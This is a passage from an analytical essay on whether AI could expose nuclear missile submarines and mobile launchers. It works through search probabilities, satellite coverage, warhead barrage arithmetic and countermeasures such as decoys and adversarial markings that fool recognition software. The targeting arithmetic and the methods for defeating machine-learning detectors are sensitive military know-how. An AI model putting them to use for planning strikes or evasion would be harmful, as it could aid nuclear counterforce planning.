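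If the submarines stayed still, the hunters would have found all five by then. But a moving submarine can move into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found a particular one after *t* days is about 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which never reaches 100 per cent. After 180 days it is about 95 per cent, and the chance of having found all five is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent.

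If better AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the hunters would search twice as fast, and their chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 to about 45 per cent. If the attacker also had a defence that could stop all the missiles from one submarine, it would need to find only four of the five, and the chance would be about 84 per cent. An evolutionary improvement in sonar can therefore have a large effect when combined with other improvements, which supports Pimpale's emphasis on missile defence.

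But these are the chances of detecting each submarine at some point during the campaign. To attack them at the same time, the hunters would have to follow each one they found while they looked for the others, possibly for weeks. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so a hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, which is hard unless it can move faster than its target without being heard. American submarines could often do this to Soviet ones in the Cold War because they were much quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

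The hunt would also take attack submarines that the US Navy would want for a conventional war at the same time. Sending ten against each country would require 20 of the 50 it had in 2022.

Tracking from a distance with many scattered sensors has a different weakness, which is false alarms. Software has to match new detections to earlier ones, and it can link false alarms into convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work in which tracking fails beyond a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. A state can't get past that limit by building more data centres, although better sensors or detection software could reduce the number of false alarms that reach the tracker.

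Underwater drones might follow submarines instead. Most drones lack the endurance to follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so they would have to work in relays, each signalling the next before its energy ran out. Stefanick assumes a drone can signal another up to 10 kilometres away. At that range, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair.

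If AI made drones ten times cheaper, a rich state might consider buying that many. The harder problem is that the submarine could detect the drones' calls. Stefanick considers even calls that carry 10 kilometres too loud to be secret, and halving that range to 5 kilometres would raise the number of drones needed to 400,000.

Bruce Jones and David Victor of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, also stress communication. *AI below the waterline* (2026), which Brookings published that September, concludes that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, Jones and Victor argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of many connected devices that find and attack targets together. They expect stealth to matter more than connectivity. On land or in the air, AI can combine the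 output of thousands of sensors within seconds, but an underwater drone may have no quick and quiet way to report what it has heard.

Progress with large drones has been slow too. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US Navy's Orca has had about five years of delays, and that another American design, the Manta Ray, may be a decade from operational use. AI should help drones navigate and make decisions by themselves, but it is unlikely to help as much with batteries or the range of a quiet signal.

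### Who thinks the oceans will become transparent?

The most worrying forecast comes from *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University, which asked whether science would make missile submarines detectable by the 2050s. They looked at broad areas of future technology instead of the devices then attracting attention, and they used Intelfuze, software that intelligence analysts use to turn uncertain and conflicting evidence into probabilities. They judged that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent in most circumstances, and very likely from some perspectives. By their estimate, progress in hiding submarines would only lower the probability from very likely to likely.

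Their approach has an advantage over going through known technologies one at a time, as Sanchez did, because the method that eventually exposes submarines may not be on anyone's list yet. But it relies on judgements about inventions that don't exist, and nobody can check those judgements against a detection range. A rival may also be able to detect a submarine without being able to follow it.

The forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest. Stefanick is confident that American submarines will stay safe for the next 20 years, to about 2045, but says only that they will probably stay safe "beyond" that. The Australian forecast is for the decade after that. AI could bring its date forward by speeding up sensing research. If the pace doubled from 2026, the technology otherwise expected in 2055 would arrive in about 2040.

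David Stupples, an engineering professor at City St George's in London, expects a much earlier change. Asia Times reports that he thinks AI could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar exposed aircraft in the last century. An AI system would combine many sources of data, run continuously, and learn to predict where submarines will go. Prediction could help a great deal in a strait or near a port, but it would help less in the open ocean, where a captain can choose a route at random.

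The boldest claim comes from engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, who in August 2025 described an AI system that combines readings from sonobuoys and hydrophones with data on water temperature and salinity. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located its target about 95 per cent of the time. However, both the targets and the sea were simulated.

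Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal replied for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation. According to Asia Times, they argued that a 5 per cent survival rate would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on what the target submarines sound like. China has worked for years on such a network in the South China Sea, but the reports don't show that it has built and tested enough of it to achieve that rate. Black and Kaushal took the announcement seriously as a statement of intent, since China clearly wants to keep foreign submarines out of the waters near its coast.

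Even a true 95 per cent success rate would not be enough against a large fleet. If ten American submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 40 per cent.

### Whose submarines are most exposed?

American submarines are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean directly from port. By Stefanick's figures, searching for them would take about ten times as long as searching Russian or Chinese patrol areas.

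China would have to search for American missile submarines far from home. Erickson (2026) finds that China is getting better at hunting submarines inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but that its ability remains much more limited beyond it. He also finds that America's undersea advantages are eroding. In testimony to a US commission on China, Horowitz (2026) suggested that China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea technology over 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. He expects the challenge to be greatest in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait.

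Britain and France also have quiet submarines and access to the Atlantic. *Climate Change and Military Power* simulated how sound travels through the seas of 1970–1999 and 2070–2099, and found that warming could make submarines significantly harder to hear in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic. But Britain has a single submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need only one lucky detection.

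Russia's newest missile submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones, but they patrol mainly in seas close to Russia, where its navy can protect them. Since Finland joined NATO, their northern bases have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. Growing ship traffic has raised background noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, which gives the submarines some cover.

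China's fleet appears the most exposed. It is small, its bases are close to American allies, and its submarines have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor to reach the open Pacific. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarines as noisier than Russia's Akula attack submarines, a design from the 1980s. Later versions are probably quieter. A retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States couldn't be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and urged the navy to follow each one from the moment it left port.

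Sanchez limits his reassurance to forces that are survivable now, so it may not apply to every Chinese submarine. Stefanick expects Chinese and Russian submarines to survive, partly because he assumes that both countries will improve their sensors and software in parallel with the United States. A state that had lost its AI could not count on keeping pace in this way. Distance, noise and the difficulty of communicating underwater would still protect its submarines, but its navy would become worse, relative to its rival's, at hearing the forces hunting them.

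## Can AI find mobile missiles?

Radar and cameras are almost useless against a submarine but work well on a truck, so Pimpale considers mobile launchers the easier target. He thinks a state could already build satellites that follow trucks across an entire country. AI would speed up manufacturing and help merge pictures from different satellites, but he doesn't think a lack of AI has held anyone back. A launcher survives because it can drive away before a missile reaches the place where a satellite saw it.

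A mobile missile has to be out on the road to hide. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons whose locations their rivals know. An attacker who struck without warning could treat the launchers as fixed, unhardened targets and wouldn't need to track them. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, no country has ever sent its whole mobile force out of its peacetime bases. Doing so would be extraordinary and dangerous, and it might provoke the attack the state feared.

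Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that satellites might spot crews preparing to move the launchers out of their garrisons. A rival may then not have to track the launchers after they leave. Watching garrisons is much easier for image-recognition software than searching a continent, because garrisons stay in the same place. A rival who saw these preparations and believed war was imminent could be tempted to strike first.

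### How a satellite sees a truck

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, so over land they can see the ground about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. A satellite could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the 8,760 hours, and they conclude that optical satellites alone are no significant threat to nuclear forces. Pimpale is less reassured, because an attacker can wait for good weather. For a surprise attack outside a crisis, 64 hours a year would be enough. But launchers leave their garrisons in a crisis, and the crisis may end before the sky clears.

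Radar works at night and through cloud. *Synthetic aperture radar* uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, and so produces a detailed picture of the ground. *Moving-target radar* relies on the Doppler effect, the slight change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object is moving. This is hard from orbit because the satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second and a truck at 40 km/h moves at 11 metres a second, so the truck accounts for a tiny part of the change. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has still detected passenger cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

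Moving-target radar loses a launcher when it parks, and the most detailed radar images cover only a small area, so a satellite network would have to switch between the two modes every time a launcher stopped. Radar satellites also view the ground at an angle, which leaves deep valleys in shadow. Pimpale notes that Russia and China deliberately run many of their patrol routes through mountains.

Other sources can fill some of the gaps. Several satellites together can locate a radio transmitter if the crew transmits. Pimpale suggests collecting video from dashboard cameras on roads that missile launchers share with civilians, hacking the cameras if necessary. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects better tracking to come from many such brief glimpses, including phone tracking, security cameras and reports from insiders, with AI directing the search. Drones could watch a road for hours,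 but each sees only what is in its line of sight and, in peacetime, would violate the other country's airspace.

Launchers usually travel in convoy with other vehicles, and the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next* explains that military satellites typically look for a known group of these vehicles. Software can learn this sort of pattern. A solid-fuel missile can travel already fuelled and probably needs a smaller convoy, so it is harder to recognise. Russia's and China's long-range mobile missiles use solid fuel.

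Developers of software for finding mobile missiles would have better training data than a navy hunting submarines, because satellites can photograph real launchers at their garrisons. But a state can disguise its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on one that looked from the outside like an ordinary articulated lorry, of which it had hundreds of thousands. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state may not use all its disguises in peacetime exercises, so some could appear for the first time on the day of the attack. In a long conventional war, developers could use the software's mistakes to improve it, but the run-up to a nuclear war probably wouldn't allow that.

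Even without disguises, a low error rate can produce many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 100 launchers are driving among 300,000 lorries, and the software recognises every launcher but also mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would report about 400 launchers, of which about 300 would be lorries. An attacker could check each one again from another angle, or follow vehicles from the garrison gate to avoid confusing them with lorries later. But checking takes time, and following works only until the launcher enters a tunnel that lorries also use.

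### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h, and a satellite last saw it 30 minutes before a warhead arrives. It could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys vehicles within 5 kilometres, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker would need about 16 warheads to cover the circle. This is called a *barrage*, and the number of warheads is roughly

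N ≈ (v × t / r)²

where *v* is the launcher's speed, *t* is the time between the last sighting and the explosion, and *r* is the distance at which a warhead destroys vehicles. The number rises with the square of the time, so it falls very quickly as the gap shrinks.

| Time from last sighting to impact | How this could come about | Launcher is within | Warheads needed, by area alone |
|---|---|---|---|
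| 4 hours | A satellite network that passes six times a day | 160 km | about 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | A picture 30 minutes old, then a land-based missile | 40 km | 64 |
| 30 minutes | A land-based missile fired at the moment of sighting | 20 km | 16 |
| 10 minutes | A nearby submarine's missile fired at the moment of sighting | 6.7 km | about 2 |

The speed and radius are illustrative assumptions, and the number of warheads needed is sensitive to both. A sample research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), describes launchers moving tens of kilometres in gaps of tens of minutes. That suggests a speed nearer 60 km/h, which would raise the number of warheads from 16 to 36. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so a warhead with a fifth of the power would reach about 2.9 kilometres instead of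 5. At 40 km/h, the attacker would then need 47 warheads.

Comparing areas also underestimates the number of warheads needed, because the areas they cover have to overlap to leave no gaps. Covering the 20-kilometre circle takes at least 20 warheads, and covering the 6.7-kilometre one takes four. But a launcher that keeps to the roads can only be where the roads are. In a valley with a single road, four warheads would cover 20 kilometres of the road in each direction.

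AI can help most by cutting the time it takes to find a launcher in satellite pictures and pass on its position. Suppose analysts take 20 minutes to do this, and a nearby submarine's missile takes another 10 minutes to arrive. The total is 30 minutes, so the barrage takes 16 warheads. Software that did the analysts' part in one minute would cut the total to 11 minutes and the barrage to about two warheads.

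After that, software can save almost no more time, because the remaining delay is the missile's flight. Even if the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was at the moment of firing, the missile would take 10 minutes to arrive, and the launcher could drive 6.7 kilometres in that time. With land-based missiles, which would take 30 minutes, the attacker would need 16 warheads even with perfect tracking. The attacker can shorten the flight time only by moving its weapons closer, which the other side may notice.

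This matters a great deal when the attacker has to destroy a whole force. If all 132 of the long-range mobile launchers that Kristensen and Korda counted in China were on the road, firing 16 warheads at each would take about 2,100, well over half the American stockpile, before any were aimed at silos. Firing two at each would take 264, which the United States could spare.

A weapon that could search for the launcher on its own would escape the limit. Fetter and Sankaran write that autonomous vehicles could in principle find and target launchers using live satellite updates, their own sensors and machine learning. A drone already circling nearby might need only a minute or two to reach its target. But it would first have to get there and then stay in the air over a country trying to shoot it down.

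### How many satellites would it take?

The current debate goes back to *The New Era of Counterforce*, which Lieber and Daryl Press published in 2017. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces their collaboration to an article from more than ten years earlier, "The End of MAD?" (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction). Others had also worked on the problem, including Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who assessed China's mobile missiles against American tracking technology in 2007.

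Lieber and Press argued that concealment was weakening by comparing the present with the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could intercept a wider range of signals. But they acknowledged that finding mobile missiles was still a major challenge.

The Stanton proposal criticises them for treating small gaps in satellite coverage as unimportant. A launcher's crew can predict when a satellite will pass overhead, hide until it has gone, and then drive. With three 20-minute gaps in a night, a launcher travelling at 40 km/h could move 40 kilometres without any satellite seeing it. The attacker would then not know where it was for as long as it stayed hidden.

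As with submarines, the attacker needs to know where the whole force is at once. Some launchers will be out of sight whenever it decides to strike, so it would have to track them all for days or weeks beforehand. Even with a 95 per cent chance of locating each of 100 launchers, it would fail to locate five on average.

A constellation of 21 radar satellites that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007 would have left large gaps in coverage. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The satellites could have taken detailed pictures of a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. They could have watched it for moving targets 40 to 67 per cent of the time, but only on the most optimistic assumptions and only for fairly fast vehicles. Even with 67 per cent coverage, a launcher crew could do all its driving during the gaps.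 Raising picture coverage to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald ran simulations with random variation to test how well different sets of satellites detected launchers, and modelled how unsure the attacker would be about each launcher's position. He then planned attacks by covering the areas where each launcher might be with a pattern of shapes, much as in the barrage above. Against adversaries modelled on real nuclear forces, tracking took 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that countermeasures were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles unsafe.

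That conclusion may not hold for cost. The Finnish company ICEYE makes radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the budget office's satellites could. Matching 88 of those would take about 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion, which would save little. But if AI cut their cost to a tenth, as Pimpale forecasts for military hardware in general, the total would fall to between $4 billion and $9 billion. A fleet of that size is no longer far-fetched, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in April 2024.

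The comparison is rough, because the prices come from different years and a small radar may be worse at picking out slow vehicles. But cheap hardware looks much more useful for finding trucks than for finding submarines, because radar is known to detect trucks. If the satellites became that cheap, MacDonald's reassurance would depend on countermeasures such as decoys and jamming, and on the minutes a missile spends in flight.

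### How many Chinese missiles would survive?

In 2020 the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang published a model of how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American first strike. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies the model to China's forces in 2025 and to a hypothetical force in 2035, using detection probabilities based on Wu's study. It assumes that launchers sit in garrisons in peacetime and move to underground sites in a crisis, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them. For 2035, it also assumes that every mobile missile brigade now deployed or in development has all its launchers.

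CSIS found that very few of China's mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime, though more would survive on high alert. But if American surveillance kept improving, a strike in the 2030s would leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. None of China's silos would survive an attack today, and even if China armed all its new silos over the next decade, only two or three of their missiles would be left.

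Twenty-two launchers is a sixth of the 132 China already has, and a smaller share of the larger force CSIS assumed for 2035. The United States would have to destroy at least five in every six launchers that were already on alert. The barrage arithmetic suggests this would be very difficult if the launchers were moving. The underground sites probably explain much of the difference, because a site stays where it is after a satellite has found it. Launchers that kept moving would be easier to see but harder to hit. CSIS says peacetime survival will remain very low unless China changes how it disperses its launchers.

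The 30 warheads would each yield 425 kilotons, and CSIS accepts that they would devastate American cities. Most academics would say that is enough to deter anyone. But supporters of missile defence want future systems to stop attacks of this size. The present American system would run out of interceptors after about eleven warheads. Even a system with enough interceptors and a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only about a 29 per cent chance of stopping all 30.

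CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit China's weakness. If the United States kept half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, it would have too few left to attack China's forces and would have to add conventional cruise missiles. A war with China might already have used those up, and they couldn't reach the silo fields deep inside China.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

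In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Tel Aviv from trucks in its western desert. The American-led coalition diverted hundreds of strike flights to look for the trucks, but the effort was largely fruitless, according to an article in Breaking Defense. Twenty years later the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, still thought that "finding mobile missiles is very tough", according to the Arms Control Association. But the coalition was not hunting nuclear weapons. CSIS cites the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argued in 2014 that the intelligence and the stakes would be very different in a hunt for nuclear weapons. CSIS considers Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 a closer example.

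Israel claims it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next ones. If Israel's figure is right, it destroyed about ten launchers a day during the twelve-day war.

This was a great success for a country protecting its cities, but it would have been a catastrophe as a disarming first strike, because about 240 launchers survived and some of the other 120 may have fired before Israel reached them. Conventional launchers are also easier to hunt than nuclear ones, because they give away their positions when they fire and then have to reload, while a nuclear launcher needs to fire only once.

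CSIS attributes the result to years of preparation. Israel had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled attack drones into the country, and it combined these with precision weapons. The account doesn't mention AI, so the campaign is better evidence for the usefulness of spies than of software. AI may well have helped sort the intelligence, but Israel would still have needed the informers and the drones.

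Israel also controlled the air over much of Iran, so its aircraft and drones could wait above an area until a launcher appeared, avoiding the delay of a long missile flight. CSIS warns that the United States could not count on controlling the air in a war with China, and Pimpale thinks Russian and Chinese air defences could identify and shoot down most drones. China is also about six times the size of Iran, and Russia about ten times. Most importantly, an attacker can't spend twelve days hunting the launchers of a state that could answer with nuclear weapons on the first day. Against Russia or China, it would have to rely mainly on satellites and missiles, and would again need enough warheads to cover the area each launcher could reach during a missile's flight.

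But strong air defences don't protect everything. That same month, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine got past Russia's air defences by hiding small drones in cargo trucks, and hit some 40 aircraft. Experts cited by CSIS estimate that the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Ukraine didn't have to track the bombers, because they were parked at known airfields. Russia's and China's mobile launchers are also parked at known bases in peacetime.

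## Can a state that is behind in AI keep its forces hidden?

Many ways of hiding forces need no AI. An army can hang nets over roads or build dummy launchers with ordinary factories and labour, so a state that falls behind in AI does not automatically fall behind in hiding its forces. But some measures need good software, and nearly all measures work better if the state knows what its rival can see.

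| Measure | How it protects the force | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Netting and tunnels | Satellites lose sight of the launcher | None |
| Faster driving | The launcher could be anywhere in a larger area | None |
| Radio silence and landlines | The rival has no transmissions to locate | None |
| Decoys | The rival must check or attack more targets | Little, unless the rival is very good at spotting fakes |
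| Jamming | Noise drowns out the radar echo | Little against simple radars, more against radars that adapt |
| Patrols in protected home waters | Friendly ships and sensors keep hunters away | Some, to process sonar data |
| Quieter submarines | Sonar picks them up only at shorter range | Possibly a lot, to keep up with the rival's sensors |
| Fooling recognition software | The rival's AI mislabels what it sees | A lot |
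| Defending command networks | The rival can't steal positions or block orders | A lot, except for backups that avoid computers |
| Knowing what the rival can see | The state can drop tricks that have stopped working | A lot, though spies can help |

### Nets, decoys and faster trucks

Decoys are a simple way to make an attack much harder, even for a rival with better AI. Suppose the hypothetical state with sixty mobile launchers has all of them on the road, and its rival tracks them closely enough to destroy each one with two warheads. The rival needs 120 warheads. If the state adds 240 decoys that look exactly like launchers, the rival needs 600, because it has to target the decoys too.

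Now suppose the rival's software learns to recognise 90 per cent of the decoys. Only 24 decoys still pass as launchers, and the rival needs 168 warheads, so better AI has removed most of the protection. But the software will probably reject some real launchers too. If it mistakes 5 per cent of them for decoys, three will survive on average.

Driving faster also protects mobile launchers, whatever software the rival has. In the ten minutes that a nearby submarine's missile takes to arrive, a launcher moving at 60 km/h instead of 40 can reach more than twice the area, so the rival needs about four warheads to destroy it instead of two. Winter-Levy warned on 80,000 Hours that driving faster makes accidents more likely, a serious drawback when the truck carries a nuclear missile.

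Fetter and Sankaran write that a state can use camouflage to hide its forces from cameras, and jammers and radar-absorbing materials to hide them from radar. To avoid satellites that detect radio signals, it can communicate by landline, laser or very short transmissions. They think deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one would be fairly simple and cheap.

Thomas MacDonald, whose thesis found radar tracking vulnerable to cheap countermeasures, later argued that other researchers underestimate mobile missiles because they implicitly assume that crews operate them badly. According to *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), CISAC's summary of his talk at Stanford University, simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep the missiles survivable today, and technical countermeasures, some already in use, could do so into "the near future". This is more reassuring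 for a state worried about the next few years than for one worried about the late 2030s.

Submarines have simple protections too. Winter-Levy suggested playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. This could work well against a network of scattered sensors, because tracking software fails when it receives too many false detections. Russia and China can also place sensors in the waters near home where their submarines patrol, and can sabotage any that a rival puts there.

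Navies already reduce the magnetic field of their hulls. Fetter and Sankaran write that almost nothing is public about how well this works, but that experts commonly assume a reduction of 95 to 99 per cent. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, a 99 per cent reduction cuts a magnetic detector's range by a factor of about 4.6. A rival would need a detector a hundred times as sensitive to regain that range.

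Destroying satellites is a less dependable way to keep forces hidden. Lalwani said on 80,000 Hours that a state could shoot down satellites in a crisis to open gaps in which its launchers could move, though this would be provocative. Shooting down a few dozen large satellites might be feasible, but a network of thousands of small ones would survive many losses, and its owner could launch replacements. SpaceX puts 60 Starlink satellites into orbit with one Falcon 9 rocket. Pimpale's cost-exchange ratio works against the lagging state here, since it could end up paying more for each anti-satellite missile than its rival pays for each satellite.

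### Fooling software and protecting networks

Recognition software can fail badly when conditions change. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program trained on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking at several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Defense One reported that result in 2021, and newer software would probably cope better with a change of angle. But an attacker would still have to worry that its software was wrong while reporting a high success rate.

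A state can also cause such failures deliberately. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it, such as a stop sign with markings that make a driverless car misread it. Researchers have found that an example designed to fool one system often fools others, even ones that work differently. A lagging state could therefore build an imitation of the rival's software, find markings that fool the imitation, and paint them on its launchers. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a technologically sophisticated state might defeat the rival's software without knowing how it works, and that Russia or China could help North Korea or Iran do the same.

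In the experiment by Papernot and colleagues that Fetter and Sankaran cite, the researchers couldn't see inside the target system, but they built an imitation of it from the labels it gave to images. A lagging state would not have such labels, because a rival's military would not reveal which trucks its software had flagged. The lagging state would have to guess, and its guesses would probably get worse as the rival's software moved further ahead of anything it could build or copy.

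A weaker state sometimes fools advanced software without trying. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused America's Patriot missile defence system. Its developers had to modify the software eleven times before it worked against those missiles. An attacker attempting a disarming first strike would have no time to make such fixes.

Falling behind in AI probably does the most harm in computer security. A rival that broke into the lagging state's networks could steal submarine patrol orders instead of searching the ocean. Even the United States has had such weaknesses. In the 1990s its defence department discovered an electronic back door through which intruders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines, and it has since found serious vulnerabilities in the new Columbia class. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that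 AI can now find such flaws.

However, a state can keep its most important functions away from computers. A submarine captain can choose a route at sea and tell nobody, so there is no file of the route for a rival to steal. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, so a rival can't prevent retaliation just by cutting communications. Other states have command bunkers 700 metres underground.

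In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that states could probably harden their nuclear systems well enough to keep a credible second strike without leading in AI. They also think China could very likely steal an advanced American model if it wanted to. A stolen model could help China find and fix flaws in its own networks, if it had the compute to run the model.

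### Geist's argument that AI helps the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than detection. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons why more data may not let an attacker find everything.

One problem is that an analyst's data may be false. A sensor can be faulty, and a report about troop movements may come from an enemy agent. The analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, but any data used to choose that theory may also be false.

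Good decoys weaken the case for combining different sensors. Combining them helps only if their errors are independent, and a good decoy causes errors in all of them at once. If a dummy launcher has the same shape, radar echo and radio transmissions as a real one, a rival learns little by checking it with a camera, a radar and a radio receiver.

Geist's other reason is that the calculation may be too hard. Suppose ten identical lorries enter a tunnel, one of them carrying a missile, and ten come out in an unknown order. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the lorries that went in with those that came out. After a second tunnel, there are about 13 trillion possible histories. Extra sensors can rule some of these out, but the software must then reconcile more information. Geist argues that the computing needed can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so an attacker might not get an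 answer in time to strike.

The numbers in this example overstate the problem, because good software doesn't check every possibility. Lin adds that the theoretical results apply to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Software can often find an approximate answer quickly, which might satisfy a government that wants to limit the damage from a nuclear war but is less useful to one that has to find every launcher. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's view that some of these problems may be intractable even for extremely advanced AI, and said he didn't know whether he would go that far.

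The tunnel hampers an attacker even if computing power is unlimited. If no sensor can distinguish the ten lorries, the attacker has no data on which one carries the missile, and no software can work it out. The attacker has to follow or destroy all ten. Geist's point about bad data is therefore more dependable than his point about computation.

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe how AI could produce the deception. In a *generative adversarial network*, one program makes fakes while another tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other. Developers have used this method to make photographs of people who don't exist. A military could use it to imitate how a launcher appears to a radar, or to produce signals that make no sense to people or software. It could also add fake features to its real radio traffic, so a rival would have no clean examples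 to train on. Geist and Blumenthal call systems that plan such deception automatically "fog of war machines". In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes them as combining faked media with false signals and radar deception.

A state that falls behind in AI also keeps the advantage of knowing its own forces. It can photograph its launchers from every angle, test disguises in its own simulators, and discard those that fail, while the rival has to learn from whatever its sensors happen to detect.

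Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military AI, expects AI to make hiding harder, but he concludes in *Hyperwar* that camouflage, deception and decoys will become more valuable. He and Geist disagree about whether AI will favour the side that is hiding or the side that is searching, yet a government could take the same practical advice from both.

### When the hider has the weaker AI

Geist's argument is most convincing when both sides have similar AI. A lagging state would have to train its fakes against a weaker detector than its rival's, so fakes that passed its own tests might not fool the rival. Pimpale expects states with weaker AI to struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough, and this lag could affect deception software as well as hardware.

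A rival that had seen through a state's disguise would want to keep quiet about it and might act as if the disguise still worked, so the state might continue to rely on decoys that no longer fooled anyone. The leading state could also use deception to conceal what it can see. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

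Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War were more successful than most analysts have recognised. Winter-Levy cited their research to show that the Soviet Union was somewhat slow, from the 1960s to the 1980s, to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. The United States could never destroy the whole force, but a state can apparently be more exposed than outside experts believe, and for a long time.

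A lagging state may therefore remain afraid even if its deception works. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world" in which neither side can tell how strong it is, and they quote the strategist Paul Bracken, who says it is "hard to prove" that deception will work. The rival may well hold back from attacking because it doubts it can track the lagging state's forces, but the lagging state's leaders can't see those doubts and so take little comfort from them.

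### The race between advantage and adaptation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's test, the race between the rival's advantage and the threatened state's adaptation, can be written as a simple sum. Adapting includes noticing the problem. If the advantage becomes usable after *u* years, the threatened state notices after *n* years, and its response then takes *a* years, the window lasts

n + a − u

years. If the result is zero or less, the window never opens.

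Reliable figures for *a* are easiest to find for submarines. Britain's next class is taking about 15 years from the start of construction to first service, not counting design. A reasonable guess for netting and simple decoys is a few months to a year, because ordinary workshops can make them. New launchers and tunnels would probably take several years, because launchers need specialised production lines and tunnels need a lot of digging.

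The table uses one year for decoys and fifteen for submarines. The five-year figure is the top of Pimpale's range for how long it would take to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to strike. The other numbers are invented.

| Type of lead | Usable after | Noticed after | Window if decoys are enough | Window if new submarines are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with visible construction | 5 years | 1 year | none | 11 years |
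| Fast | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 14½ years |
| Hidden breakthrough in data processing | 1 year | 6 years | 6 years | 20 years |

If decoys are enough to protect mobile launchers, a slow lead should not expose them, because the state has time to build decoys while its rival is still launching satellites. Submarines look much worse in the table, but the last column applies only if the rival's advantage makes current submarines trackable, and the evidence on sonar and satellites gives little reason to expect that soon. The state could also shorten the time its submarines are exposed by keeping them in protected waters or adding noise decoys while it built new submarines.

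With a fast lead, even a state that reacts promptly may be exposed for some months. Winter-Levy pointed out that the leading state would face delays too. It would have to test the new system, rewrite its military plans and persuade its leaders to trust the system, and faster technology does not automatically speed up these steps. If they took an extra year, the six-month window for launchers in the table would close before the leading state could use it.

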